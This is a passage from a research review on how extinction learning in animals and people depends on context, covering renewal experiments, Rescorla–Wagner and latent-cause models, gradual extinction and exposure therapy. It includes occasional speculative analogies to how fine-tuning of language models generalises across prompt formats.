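Rosas and Callejas-Aguilera had reported the predicted effect in rats that learned to avoid a flavour after becoming ill. Nelson and Lamoureux (2015), in *Contextual control of conditioning is not affected by extinction*, point out that the earlier analysis did not directly compare rats with and without extinction. The rats that had undergone extinction also appeared to have a stronger aversion in the original box, so they had more aversion to lose when the box changed.

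Nelson and Lamoureux used a video game to look for the effect in people, and expected to find it. Players clicked a mouse to fire at an enemy spaceship and learned to hold their fire when a coloured light warned of an attack. The context was the background, a photograph of a nebula or galaxy. An earlier study with this game had found evidence of attention that did not depend on renewal. After extinction, players solved a difficult problem faster when the background held a clue to the answer.

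In the first experiment, with 144 students, some learned that a purple light no longer signalled an attack, and then learned that a yellow light did. Against a new background, they responded to the yellow light no differently from students who had had no extinction. The data were 6.6 times as likely if extinction had no effect as if it had one. Other students showed AAB renewal to the purple light, both when training with the yellow light would have begun and after it had ended. Students could therefore tell the backgrounds apart, and extinction depended on the background.

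Extinction in that experiment was brief and incomplete. The second experiment, with 98 people, used more extinction and trained the new light while the old one was being extinguished. There was a hint that a new background weakened the response, but only in players who had not had extinction, which was the reverse of the prediction. In the third experiment, with 105 people, the response to the old light was renewed again, and the response to the new light may have weakened on one of four test trials. That experiment had no comparison group without extinction.

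The fourth experiment, with 51 people, added the missing comparison. Players held their fire less in response to the new light when the background changed (p = 0.003), but the reduction was similar with and without extinction. The odds were about 9 to 1 against extinction having altered the effect of the background. Because of a programming error, players in the extinction groups experienced one attack after the old light and had one fewer pairing with the new light. If anything, both differences should have made the predicted effect more likely.

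These experiments limit the theory but don't refute it. Players in the fourth experiment may have been attending to the background all along, in which case extinction could not have increased their attention to it. The restaurant and garden tasks also record what people say they believe, whereas the game records what they do, and beliefs and actions could depend on context differently. Ogallar, Ramos Álvarez and colleagues (2017), in a review that Rosas co-wrote, call for independent measures of attention to context. If the theory did apply to language models, training a model to refuse requests in chat could also make unrelated skills taught in the same stage depend on the chat context. The mixed results in animals and people are a weak basis for expecting that.

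### A first lesson that stays in its box

A rat can also learn that a sound is unimportant before the sound has signalled anything. If it hears a tone many times on its own, later pairings with shock produce less fear of the tone, an effect psychologists call latent inhibition. In *An assessment of context-specificity of the CS-preexposure effect*, Nakajima, Takahashi and Blaisdell (2006) found that a change of context weakened latent inhibition in rats, and they list earlier studies with the same result. These findings count against the idea that only second lessons are tied to context, because the rat hears the tone alone first, with no earlier lesson to contradict.

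Miller and colleagues compared latent inhibition with extinction in 48 rats. Each rat heard one sound 32 times alone and then four times with a shock (latent inhibition), and another sound four times with a shock and then 32 times alone (extinction). Half of the rats later heard each sound in the box where they had learned about it, and the other half heard it in a box where it had never been played. To measure fear, Miller and colleagues timed how long the thirsty rats took to complete five seconds of licking during the sound. Rats tested in the different box were more afraid (F(1,86) = 28.81, p < 0.01), and the order of training made no measurable difference.

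The second experiment used another 48 rats and 96 presentations of each sound alone. The rats received shocks in one box, heard the sounds without shock in another, and took the critical test in a third, where they had never heard the tested sound. They again showed more fear in the third box than in the box where they had heard the sound without shock (F(1,88) = 17.26, p < 0.01), regardless of whether the training with or without shock had come first.

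This is close to the order swap needed in experiments on language models. If second lessons were the ones tied to context, putting the shocks second should have made fear weaker in the third box. Fear was stronger there in both orders, so the lesson that didn't carry over was always the one in which nothing followed the sound.

Miller and colleagues conclude that learning about a cue without an outcome can be tied to its context, whether it happens before or after the cue is paired with the outcome. That is hard to reconcile with Bouton and Nelson's finding that inhibition carried over to a new context. As a possible explanation, Miller and colleagues note that in latent inhibition the rat has no reason to expect an outcome when the sound comes alone, while in conditioned inhibition training the light makes it expect food. But a rat also expects an outcome at the start of extinction, so expectation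 alone can't explain why extinction depends on context as latent inhibition does.

They also describe an explanation that involves no memory of safety. After a sound has been played many times in one box, the box itself may bring the sound to mind, so the sound has less effect when it plays. That could happen in either order, which fits their results. This explanation doesn't account for why Nelson's rats lost whichever of two conflicting lessons they had learned second.

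If refusal also generalises poorly regardless of when a model learns it, teaching it earlier would not make it carry over to settings outside chat.

### When simple conditioning weakens

Bouton's account also requires that what is learned first transfers well to new contexts. Lever-pressing is one exception, and Nelson and Lamoureux's fourth experiment found another. Players responded less to the new light against a different background, even without extinction. Training may have been too brief, since they had seen the light paired with an attack only four times. Hall and Honey, whose work Nelson and Lamoureux cite, linked weaker conditioning to greater sensitivity to context.

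The answer can also depend on what an experimenter compares. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats learned that a cue signalled sucrose or alcohol. Moving them to a second box did not reduce their responding. But during extinction, rats that stayed in the first box responded more than those that had moved. The first box may itself have become associated with the reward, which would have raised responding there without a loss of learning in the second box.

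In *Context specificity of both acquisition and extinction of a Pavlovian conditioned response*, Starosta, Uengoer and colleagues (2016) controlled for this by equalising what the animals had learned in each context. Responding to a cue that signalled only reward was still highly specific to its context. They propose that the context can increase or decrease the strength of an association. Context can therefore influence responding even when a cue is unambiguous, though ambiguity may increase that influence.

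*Contextual Change After Fear Acquisition Affects Conditioned Responding* reports that changing the context after fear conditioning affects people's later responses. Some studies of taste aversion also find that responses depend on context after simple conditioning. But in the rat experiments on food and fear that Nelson reviewed in 2009, good transfer between contexts was more common.

### How pigeons learned what counted as the context

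Most experimenters choose the context themselves, usually by building two distinctive boxes. In *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025) instead made two possible contexts compete. Their seven pigeons moved freely around a cross-shaped arena 3.5 metres across. Each arm had its own coloured lighting and a large landmark, and the birds pecked at pictures on small touchscreens near the floor.

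In each session, a pigeon in one arm learned which of two new pictures on a white screen brought food when pecked. Extinction then took place in another arm, with a coloured background on the screen. For the renewal test, Peschken and colleagues restored only one part of the original setting. They either moved the pigeon back to the first arm and kept the coloured background, or kept the pigeon in the extinction arm and made the background white again.

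Restoring the white screen produced an average of 14.17 responses to the formerly rewarded picture, compared with 7.03 when the bird returned to the original arm. The arm had the smaller effect even though it would better fit most definitions of context, since it surrounded the bird throughout.

The second experiment changed the timing of the screen colour. During extinction, the colour now appeared only with the dot that the pigeon pecked to start a trial, and the screen turned white before the pictures came up. The bird saw the colour for three or four seconds less per trial, and restoring the original screen no longer produced renewal. Peschken and colleagues conclude that a stimulus becomes a context by the ordinary rules of learning, so it depends partly on how closely the stimulus coincides with the cue and its outcome.

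That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. All the pigeons did the second experiment after the first, and renewal faded with repetition, so practice may explain part of the difference. In the second experiment, the pictures also appeared on a white screen in every phase, so the test reversed a smaller change in setting. Because every test restored part of the original setting, the study can't show whether what is learned first carries over to new settings better than what is learned second.

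It does suggest a mistake to avoid when testing language models. A researcher might treat chat and code as two contexts when the fine-tuned behaviour depends on a short piece of formatting that appeared next to every request in training. If the code prompts keep that formatting, a model could pass the test without its behaviour having carried over to a new context.

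## Gradual extinction and the mathematics of surviving associations

Peschken and colleagues concluded from their work with pigeons that a stimulus becomes a context through the ordinary rules of learning. The best-known statement of those rules is a formula that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. The formula can treat the training box as another cue alongside the tone, so it can be used to calculate how much of a first lesson should remain after a second lesson.

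### Learning from prediction errors

Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, set out the rule as follows. Each stimulus *i*, whether tone or box, has a weight *w_i* that starts at zero. The value *x_i* is 1 if the stimulus is present and 0 if it is absent, and *y* is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. The animal adds up the weights of the stimuli present to predict the shock, and its fear rises with the prediction. After each trial, the weights change:

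prediction = sum of all *w_i* × *x_i*

change in *w_i* = *λ* × *x_i* × (*y* − prediction)

Here *λ* is the learning rate, a small positive number, and the part in brackets is the prediction error. Absent stimuli keep their weights, and learning stops when the prediction is right.

The same rule can be derived from gradient descent, a standard method for reducing errors. Half the squared error, ½(*y* − prediction)², has a slope of −*x_i* × (*y* − prediction) with respect to *w_i*. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope, so the weight changes by *λ* × *x_i* × (*y* − prediction), which is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. *Synchrony can destabilize reward-sensitive networks* interprets the rule in this way, and *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* notes that a closely related rule gives the same answer as linear regression. Language models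 also learn by gradient descent, but they have many layers of weights and use a different measure of error.

Suppose a rat hears a tone in box A and then gets a shock. The tone and the box have equal learning rates of 0.2. The first trial raises both weights to 0.2, and the second raises them to 0.32. They level off at 0.5 each, where together they predict the shock perfectly. The rat then hears the tone without shocks in box B, whose weight starts at 0. The prediction there starts at 0.5, and both weights fall by equal amounts until they cancel, with the tone at 0.25 and box B at −0.25.

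The error is now zero, so the tone keeps its remaining association with shock, 0.25. The prediction is 0 in box B, 0.25 in a new box C, and 0.75 back in box A, where the box adds its own 0.5. Error correction alone therefore produces partial renewal in both the ABA and ABC designs.

This simple version makes two wrong predictions. If extinction takes place in box A, the associative strengths of the tone and the box both fall from 0.5 to 0, so no fear can return in another box and AAB renewal is impossible. The rule also predicts that the rat will lose half its fear when it first hears the tone in box B, but Bouton and King's rats lost no measurable fear.

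Both errors disappear once the calculation includes the time between trials, when the rat sits in the box with no tone and no shock. Paskewitz and colleagues simulate these intervals as extra steps. During conditioning, each interval lowers the weight of the box but not of the tone, so with enough training the tone's weight approaches 1 and the box's approaches 0. Moving the rat to B then doesn't weaken its response to the tone. If extinction takes place in A instead, the tone's weight falls to 0.5 and the box's to −0.5, and the tone still produces a response of 0.5 in any other box.

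| | Trials only | Trials and intervals | Rats in fear experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response when the tone first moves to B | 0.5 | 1 | No measurable loss |
| ABA renewal | 0.75 | 0.5 | Strongest |
| ABC renewal | 0.25 | 0.5 | Weaker |
| AAB renewal | 0 | 0.5 | Hardest to detect |

The figures for trials and intervals assume very long conditioning. With less training, box A keeps a little positive weight, which strengthens ABA renewal. In the simulations by Paskewitz and colleagues, AAB renewal was the weakest by a small margin.

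The survival of the tone's association also depends on treating any negative prediction as zero. Otherwise a box with a weight of −0.5 would predict a negative shock, and every uneventful interval would count as an error and push the box's weight back up. The tone's weight would then keep falling until it reached zero.

### What the revised rule still gets wrong

In this model the extinction box itself becomes a safety signal, so it should also reduce fear of other cues. Bouton and King found no sign of this when they tested a light, though Paskewitz and colleagues cite another experiment that found it.

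Another result is harder to explain. Rats went through extinction with two cues, each in its own box, which should have made both boxes equally safe. Yet rats that then met each cue in the other cue's box were more afraid than rats that met each cue in its original box. Paskewitz and colleagues account for this by adding a feature that is active only when a particular cue and box occur together, much like Bouton's AND gate.

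Adding the combined feature brings back one of the old errors. If the feature is available during conditioning, it takes half the weight that would have gone to the tone, so moving the tone to context B again removes half the response. Paskewitz and colleagues suggest that animals may ignore such combinations until a cue becomes misleading, but they leave the details to later work. Their suggestion is close to Bouton's, that ambiguity makes an animal attend to context.

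Paskewitz and colleagues explain spontaneous recovery by assuming that negative weights fade with time and positive ones do not. In an experiment by Hendersen, rats feared a danger signal as much after 35 days as after one, but a safety signal calmed them less after the longer delay. If the inhibition acquired by the extinction box fades in the same way, less fear should recover with time when rats are tested outside that box. Paskewitz and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

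They also reproduce latent inhibition by slowing learning about familiar stimuli. But this doesn't explain why latent inhibition weakens in a new box. Miller and colleagues found that it weakens there about as much as extinction does.

### Models in which extinction erases everything or nothing

In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) trained a recurrent neural network, whose units feed back into one another, to respond to a cue as it did to the outcome that the cue predicted. When they stopped presenting the outcome, the learned response rapidly disappeared. The network relearned faster with the original outcome than with a new one, because some activity remained after the prediction had fallen almost to zero. They nonetheless describe extinction in their model as erasure, and acknowledge that the model does not show spontaneous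 recovery.

Their network receives only the cue and the outcome as input, not the surroundings, so it cannot learn an exception that applies only in one place. The Rescorla–Wagner rule also erases the whole association during extinction if the modeller doesn't include the conditioning chamber as a cue. A language model's prompt, by contrast, contains the format and the task along with the request, so training can attach part of a correction to the format.

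Rajagopal and Polk (2024), in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, make the opposite assumption. In their model of the brain's fear circuits, omitting the shock changes only the connections from the context, and the cue keeps its full association with shock. Fear returns completely in an ABA test and largely in ABC and AAB tests.

In Rajagopal and Polk's model, counterconditioning pairs the cue with a reward, which gives the cue itself a new positive association that applies in any context. The model therefore predicts that less fear will return in a third context after counterconditioning than after extinction, a prediction that experiments could test.

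### Deciding whether the old cause still applies

Latent-cause theories add a step before any association changes. The learner assumes that hidden causes produce the events it experiences, and it infers which cause produced each trial. One cause might produce tones with shocks, and another tones alone. The learner then updates only its beliefs about the cause it inferred.

Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, describe this in mathematical terms. Before a trial, the probability of each cause is proportional to:

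old cause: *b* + the sum of *e*^(−*k* × time since the trial) over the trials it has already produced

new cause: *α*

A cause is more likely if it has been active often and recently. The constant *b* keeps old causes possible however long they have been inactive, and *α* sets how readily the learner assumes a new cause. The learner multiplies each cause's prior weight by how well the cause fits the trial. For a tone without a shock, the fit is *V*(tone) × (1 − *V*(shock)), where *V* is the estimated chance that the cause produces each event. Afterwards, *V* for the responsible cause changes by *η* × (*x* − *V*), where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule again, applied within a single cause, with *η* as the learning rate.

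As an example, take the values that Song and colleagues used: *α* = 0.2, *k* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.1. A new cause starts with a *V* of 0.5 for the tone and 0.05 for the shock, and *η* is 0.2, or 0.4 for a shock that occurs. A rat that credits three pairings of tone and shock to one cause ends with a *V* of 0.744 for the tone and 0.795 for the shock. It hears the tone again 24 hours later. With time measured in hours, the calculation is:

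| | Old cause | New cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the trial | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Fit if no shock follows | 0.744 × 0.205 = 0.153 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 |
| Probability after no shock | 37% | 63% |
| Fit if a shock follows | 0.744 × 0.795 = 0.591 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| Probability after a shock | 98% | 2% |

A single missing shock makes a new cause more likely than the old one. If the rat attributes the trial to the new cause, its estimate of the old cause's danger stays at 0.795, and fear can return whenever the old cause seems to be active. If it attributes the trial to the old cause, the estimate falls to 0.636, which erases some of the original learning.

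Now suppose the day's first tone comes with a shock and the second without one. The old cause has just been active, so it remains the more likely explanation of the missing shock, by about 58% to 42%. A few well-placed shocks during extinction might therefore make the original association easier to overwrite.

### Thinning out the shocks

Gershman, Jones and colleagues tested that idea in rats in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013). Each rat heard a tone paired with a shock three times and, a day later, heard the tone 24 more times. In the standard group, none of these 24 tones ended in a shock. In the gradual group, five did, at longer and longer intervals. A "gradual reverse" group also had five shocks, but at shorter and shorter intervals. The last nine tones came without shocks in every group.

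In one experiment, with 15 or 16 rats per group, Gershman and colleagues tested for spontaneous recovery 30 days later. In the other, with 8 to 12 per group, they gave two shocks without the tone the day after extinction and tested for reinstatement the next day. The table gives the percentage of the tone's duration that the rats spent freezing at the end of extinction and in the test.

| Group | Tones followed by shock | Spontaneous recovery | Reinstatement |
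|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 24% → 28% | 13% → 54% |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 30% → 22% | 26% → 32% |
| Gradual reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | 27% → 34% | 23% → 56% |

The change in freezing was significantly lower in the gradual group than in the other two, both after 30 days (F(1,44) = 7.67, p < 0.01) and after the reminder shocks (F(1,29) = 13.13, p < 0.005). The number of shocks can't explain the difference, because the reverse group had just as many.

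The benefit took time to appear. On the day after extinction, both groups that had received shocks during extinction froze more than the standard group. In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed one rat that had no data for the 30-day test and found that both groups had also become more fearful since the end of extinction. In the reinstatement experiment, the gradual group froze less even before the tone began, so some of its advantage may have been lower fear of the box. The study did not test renewal because every stage took place in one box.

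Latent-cause theory inspired the experiment, but the original model could not explain the result. It estimated danger from the proportion of trials with a shock, which was the same in the gradual and reverse groups. Song and colleagues therefore gave recent trials more weight when choosing a cause and estimating its danger. They also assumed that rats settle between sessions on the most likely explanation of past trials, and that rats tend to repeat their last response.

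With these four changes, the model assigns all of the gradual group's trials to one cause. In the other groups, it separates a dangerous cause from a safe one, which leaves the original fear unchanged. The model ranks the groups correctly, but it predicts too large a fall in fear in the gradual group and no overall change in the reverse group, whose fear rose. Song and colleagues added the assumptions and adjusted the settings to match these results, so the fit is only modest evidence for the theory.

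Paskewitz and colleagues can produce the same benefit without hidden causes. In their most elaborate model, stimuli compete for attention, and good predictors get more of it. Early shocks keep the tone a fairly good predictor, so more of the later correction falls on the tone and less on the box.

### Smaller steps and a change of box

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, made the shocks weaker instead of rarer. After conditioning with a 0.8-milliamp shock, rats in the gradual groups received shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 milliamps on successive days, while others heard the tone alone. All the rats then had standard extinction. Across six experiments, the 46 rats in the gradual groups froze less after two or three weeks than the 47 that had only standard extinction (F(1,92) = 18.55, p < 0.001).

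The order of the shocks seems to matter. Compared with the gradual group, rats that received the same weakened shocks in a scrambled order showed more reinstatement, and rats that went straight to the weakest shock showed more spontaneous recovery. Each comparison was significant on only one of the two tests, with eight rats per group.

The fifth experiment is the most relevant to renewal. When conditioning took place in one box and extinction in another, gradual extinction led to more recovery than standard extinction, whereas in a single box it led to less. Gradual extinction also led to more recovery when three weeks passed between conditioning and extinction.

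Kennedy and colleagues based their predictions on the model in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, in which a change of box alters the learner's beliefs about which known cause is active but does not lead it to infer a new one. The benefit should therefore have survived the move. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a new box and a weaker shock together surprised the rats enough to form a new memory. Fine-tuning often changes both the format of the prompts and the desired response. If models resembled these rats, changing the response gradually might not help unless the format stayed the same.

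The evidence from people is more limited. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, compared gradual and standard extinction in 31 people, using pictures of a spider and a scorpion and an unpleasant blast of air. According to Song and colleagues, gradual extinction reduced the return of startle responses but did not affect skin responses or people's ratings of how likely the blast was. *The effect of gradual extinction training* describes a direct test of renewal, but people in the gradual group still expected the unpleasant outcome at the end of extinction, so the test could not show whether renewal had become weaker.

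### When later training should overwrite earlier learning

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, learning stops when the prediction error reaches zero, even if part of the original association remains. This fits Bouton and Swartzentruber's finding that fear returned even after very long extinction. By the same logic, once a fine-tuned model refuses every request in its training set, more of the same examples would do little to weaken whatever tendency to comply remains.

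Overwriting should resume if something brings the prediction error back. Presenting two extinguished cues together can do this, because their remaining weights add up to more than the box's negative weight can cancel. Rescorla found that rats showed less spontaneous recovery after this treatment. By the same reasoning, three cues should work better than two, but McConnell and colleagues found that three gave less protection against renewal.

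In latent-cause theory, later training overwrites the original association only if the learner attributes that training to the old cause. This is more likely when changes are small, gaps are short and the surroundings are familiar. An abrupt change preserves the original association, even if the new behaviour looks complete.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, argue that neither account identifies the right condition. They propose that animals store the proportion of rewards that were preceded by the cue, rather than the proportion of cues that were followed by a reward. The stored proportion changes when a reward arrives without the cue, but not when the cue appears without a reward.

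Jeong and colleagues taught mice that sugar water could follow either of two tones. Some mice then heard only tone A, without reward. Others heard tone A without reward in sessions where tone B was still rewarded. When the researchers restored the original arrangement, the mice that had heard only tone A relearned it within a few trials. The others took as long as they had the first time, and 40% of them never relearned it.

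A third group first had five daily sessions of tone A without reward, and then sessions in which tone B brought sugar water. Latent-cause theory predicts that the memory of tone A would already have been safe from erasure by then, yet these mice were also slow to relearn it. Jeong and colleagues think gradual extinction works by lowering an animal's estimate of how common the outcome is, without erasing the memory. Their main evidence is the speed of relearning, which can vary for other reasons, and they did not test for renewal in a new place.

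None of these accounts favours a lesson simply because it came first. In the model of Song and colleagues, a cause's prior probability depends only on the number of trials and how recent they are. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can favour the second lesson if it teaches an opposite response.

Suppose the invented word "velmar" can mean "tool", scored as +1, or "plant", scored as −1. Learning "tool" in chat splits the +1 equally between the word and the chat format, giving each 0.5. Learning "plant" in code must then move the prediction from 0.5 to −1, so the word and the code format each lose 0.75, which leaves the word at −0.25. The prediction is then −0.25 in a news article, a weak "plant", and 0.25 back in chat, a weak "tool".

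If the word takes a share *s* of every correction, its final weight is −*s*², so behaviour in a third format always follows the second lesson. Extinction moves the prediction only to zero, so the tone ends with a positive weight of *s*(1 − *s*).

This calculation leaves out a lot, including that training changes a language model's internal features as well as their weights, and that pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. But if the first meaning dominated in the news article after equal training, simple error correction would not explain it. The return of "tool" in chat would be much weaker evidence for Bouton's account, because the calculation produces that result without giving the first lesson any advantage.

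## Attempts to make extinction hold across places in people and animals

The main practical use of extinction is exposure treatment for phobias and other anxiety disorders. A therapist repeatedly exposes the patient to something they fear, such as a spider, without harm until the fear lessens. If what patients learn stays tied to the clinic, a spider at home could still frighten them. Hammerman, Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating*, say that up to half of patients relapse after exposure treatment. Researchers have tried several ways to make extinction carry over better from one place to another.

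### Spider phobia in a second room

Raeder, Merz and colleagues (2020) treated 53 people with spider phobia in up to two one-hour sessions (*The association between fear extinction, the ability to accomplish exposure*). The patients worked through seven steps with a small cellar spider, from watching it in a glass to letting it walk over an arm, and then repeated the steps with a house spider. Six weeks later, 46 returned and tried to approach a house spider twice, once in the treatment room and once in an unfamiliar room with different furniture.

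The change of room did not detectably renew patients' fear. It had no significant effect on how close they came to the spider or how much fear they reported (F(1,43) ≤ 0.21, p > 0.64), and it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either measure. Most patients could touch the spider by the end of treatment, so distances could differ little between rooms, but fear ratings could still change. At their closest point to the spider, patients reported more fear after six weeks than just after treatment, even in the original room (F(1,42) = 13.33, p = 0.001).

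Other studies have found renewal after exposure. In 1999, Mineka and colleagues reported that people with a spider phobia were more afraid a week after treatment if they were tested in a different room. Rodriguez (1999), in *Context-specificity of relapse*, varied both the room and the therapist for 65 people afraid of spiders and found modest support for renewal two weeks later. Raeder and colleagues suspect that their own two rooms were too alike, and suggest changing the experimenter as well.

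Raeder and colleagues' patients also showed no renewal in a laboratory task where a tone came with a mild shock in a virtual cafeteria and without one in a virtual flat. *Enhanced Discriminative Fear Learning of Phobia-Irrelevant Stimuli in Spider-Fearful Individuals* also reports no renewal in a similar task. In both experiments, conditioning, extinction and test followed in quick succession, which may have helped extinction carry over between places. Even so, renewal is less reliable in fearful people than in Bouton's rats.

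### Extinction in several places

One remedy is to carry out extinction in more than one place. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a reason to expect this to help. In the version that includes the time between trials, extinction in a single box lowers the tone's weight only from 1 to 0.5, because the box's negative weight cancels the rest.

With three boxes, each correction lowers the weights of the tone and the box the animal is in by the same amount. The tone therefore loses as much weight as the three boxes combined. Learning stops when the tone's weight is 0.25 and each box's weight is −0.25. After extinction in *n* boxes, the tone keeps a weight of 1/(*n* + 1).

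In Bouton's account, by contrast, extinction in more contexts means that more sights, smells and textures can bring it to mind, so a new place is more likely to share some of them. Both explanations predict that fear will fall in the original conditioning box as well as in new places.

Hammerman and colleagues compared extinction in one place with extinction in several, using mice. They paired a tone with a shock three times a day for two days, then played the tone 12 times a day without shocks for three days. Some mice had all three extinction sessions in box B, while others had one each in boxes B, C and D. By the third session, the mice that had changed boxes froze less than those that had stayed in box B, although in one of the two strains fear had briefly returned after the first move. Changing boxes also helped mice that had already explored them, so the places did not have to be new.

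Hammerman and colleagues then tested mice of the more stress-prone strain. Two days after extinction, mice that had extinction in several boxes froze less in two new boxes than mice that had it in only one (t(84) = 3.94, p < 0.0001). The two groups did not differ in the original conditioning box after 2 or 30 days. Better extinction in general can't easily explain this, because it should have reduced fear in the original box as well.

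The advantage in new boxes had disappeared by day 30, because mice trained in one box had become less afraid since the first test and mice trained in several had become more afraid. Hammerman and colleagues suggest that the first test, held in two new boxes, had given the single-box mice some extinction in several places. They therefore tested other mice in the familiar box B after 2 days and in a new box after 30. The mice trained in several boxes froze less across these two tests (F(1,34) = 7.85, p = 0.0083). Three shocks without the tone revived fear equally in both groups, so training in several boxes did not protect against reinstatement.

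Results from people also differ on whether extinction in several contexts prevents renewal in the original context. Neumann found in 2006 that it abolished both ABA and ABC renewal. In a later task with imaginary restaurants, it prevented ABC renewal but had no detectable effect on ABA renewal. The students in that task took longer to stop expecting the outcome when the restaurant kept changing, whereas the mice had ended up less afraid.

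Neither explanation accounts for a benefit that does not extend to the original context. Latent-cause theory may do better, because returning to the place where shocks once happened is evidence that the old, dangerous cause is active again.

### Very long extinction and occasional pairings

Therapists can't always change the setting, so extending extinction in one place would be a simpler remedy for renewal. In 2003, Denniston and colleagues weakened renewal in rats with 800 extinction trials after only 8 conditioning trials. Smaller increases had often failed, so the number of trials needed seems to be very large.

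The basic Rescorla–Wagner rule does not explain why 800 trials should work, since learning stops once the prediction is right. But if the box's negative weight fades between sessions, as Paskewitz and colleagues assume, each session starts with a new error. Suppose the tone's weight is 0.5, the box's is −0.5, and half of the box's weight fades overnight. The next day's prediction is 0.25, and correcting it lowers the tone's weight to 0.375. The tone would keep losing a quarter of its remaining weight each day. If so, spreading extinction over more days should help more than adding trials to each day.

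*Preventing Return of Fear in an Animal Model of Anxiety* (Laborda Rojas, 2013) combined very long extinction with extinction in several contexts. The test came after a delay and in a changed context, both of which can cause fear to return. Each treatment reduced the return of fear, and the two together reduced it significantly more than either did alone.

Another remedy is to let the outcome occur occasionally during extinction. Bouton and colleagues found in 2004 that this slowed relearning when the cue and outcome were paired again. This does not show that it would also weaken renewal, which follows a change of place rather than new pairings. Gradual extinction, which also keeps some shocks, even increased the later return of fear when rats changed boxes.

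Shocks given during extinction but not paired with the tone may be more useful against renewal. Paskewitz and colleagues list them among the treatments that reduce it. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, these shocks keep the extinction box from becoming a safety signal, so the box no longer protects the tone's association with shock. In the theory of Jeong and colleagues, an outcome that arrives without the cue weakens the original memory, so unpaired shocks should help there too. Few therapists could use this treatment as it stands, since it would expose patients to the harm they fear.

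### Reminders of extinction

A therapist can instead give the patient something to take with them when they leave the clinic, similar to the signal Brooks and Bouton used to reduce ABA renewal in rats. Bustamante, Uengoer and Lachnit (2016) tested this idea in *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* with 46 students, who predicted whether a patient would get stomach trouble after eating certain foods in imaginary restaurants.

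One food made the patient ill in the first restaurant but was harmless in the second, during extinction. A picture of one drink, either coffee or wine, came before the food on 8 of the 10 trials in the first restaurant, and a picture of the other drink came before it on 8 of the 10 in the second. In a third restaurant, students who saw the first restaurant's picture expected illness again, while those who saw the second restaurant's picture showed no renewal, a large difference (F(1,44) = 22.24, p < 0.001). But every student saw one of the two pictures in the third restaurant, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the second picture reducing the expectation of illness and how much from the first picture increasing it.

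The pictures might have worked as simple predictors of illness, since one had always come before it and the other never had. In a second experiment, with 58 students, Bustamante and colleagues added trials with other foods so that illness followed each picture exactly half the time. The pictures still had their effect, and they seem to have helped students recall what they had learned about the food, much as a context does in Bouton's account.

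*The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal* (Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa, 2025) included the comparison missing from the earlier work. Students rated, from 0 to 100, how likely two foods were to cause particular illnesses, first while the foods caused them and then after they had stopped causing them. The final analysis covered 68 students. A control group took the test in the same restaurant as before, and three other groups took it in a different one. Every group saw a neon picture of someone drinking juice when tested on one food, but not when tested on the other. The groups differed in how often they had seen the picture during extinction. The results below compare each of the other groups with the control group.

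| Picture during extinction | Food tested with the picture | Food tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Renewal (p = 0.006) | Renewal (p = 0.005) |
| On every trial | No renewal detected (p = 0.320) | Renewal (p < 0.001) |
| On 75% of trials | Renewal (p = 0.033) | Renewal (p = 0.003) |

The first group controls for distraction. If a striking picture reduced renewal simply by distracting people, it should have done so for these students, who had never seen it before. They showed clear renewal, so the picture's link with extinction appears to matter. However, the evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the difference between the first two groups fell short of significance when Gámez and colleagues compared them directly (p = 0.077).

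They also conclude that a reminder needs a strong link with extinction, because the picture did not prevent renewal in students who had seen it on 75% of trials. But the results for 75% and 100% did not differ significantly either (p = 0.303). Bustamante and colleagues found a large effect with pictures that appeared on 80% of trials, and a threshold between 75% and 80% is hard to believe.

In the new restaurant, students also gave higher ratings to the illness that each food had never caused. Part of the apparent renewal may therefore have been a general rise in expectations of illness in a new place. If so, AAB renewal in people is weaker evidence for Bouton's account, because some of it doesn't depend on what people learned first.

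Reminders have had mixed results outside the prediction tasks. Gámez and colleagues cite a success with drinkers and modest or null results in people afraid of spiders or public speaking. One of the public-speaking studies, by Culver and colleagues, used a distinctive pen, a neon-green clipboard and a white laboratory coat as reminders. Two of these also appeared in other phases of the study, which may have weakened their connection with the treatment. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it in patients.

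### Why some people show no renewal

Group averages hide large differences between people. In extinction tasks without fear, typically only 45–65% of participants show renewal, according to Lissek, Klass and Tegenthoff (2020), in *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect*. Whether a person shows renewal is fairly stable. In a study they cite, 47 people did the same kind of task twice, a week apart. About 64% showed renewal both times, 23% neither time, and only 13% changed.

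Lissek and colleagues then tested whether drawing attention to the context changes who shows renewal. In an ABA task with foods and restaurants, 47 people completed two versions on successive days. In the regular version, the restaurant's name and coloured frame appeared together with the food. In the other version, the name and frame appeared alone for three seconds before the food was added. The share of people who showed renewal was 26% in the regular version and 53% when the restaurant appeared first. Thirteen people showed renewal only when the restaurant appeared first, and 22 did not show it in either version.

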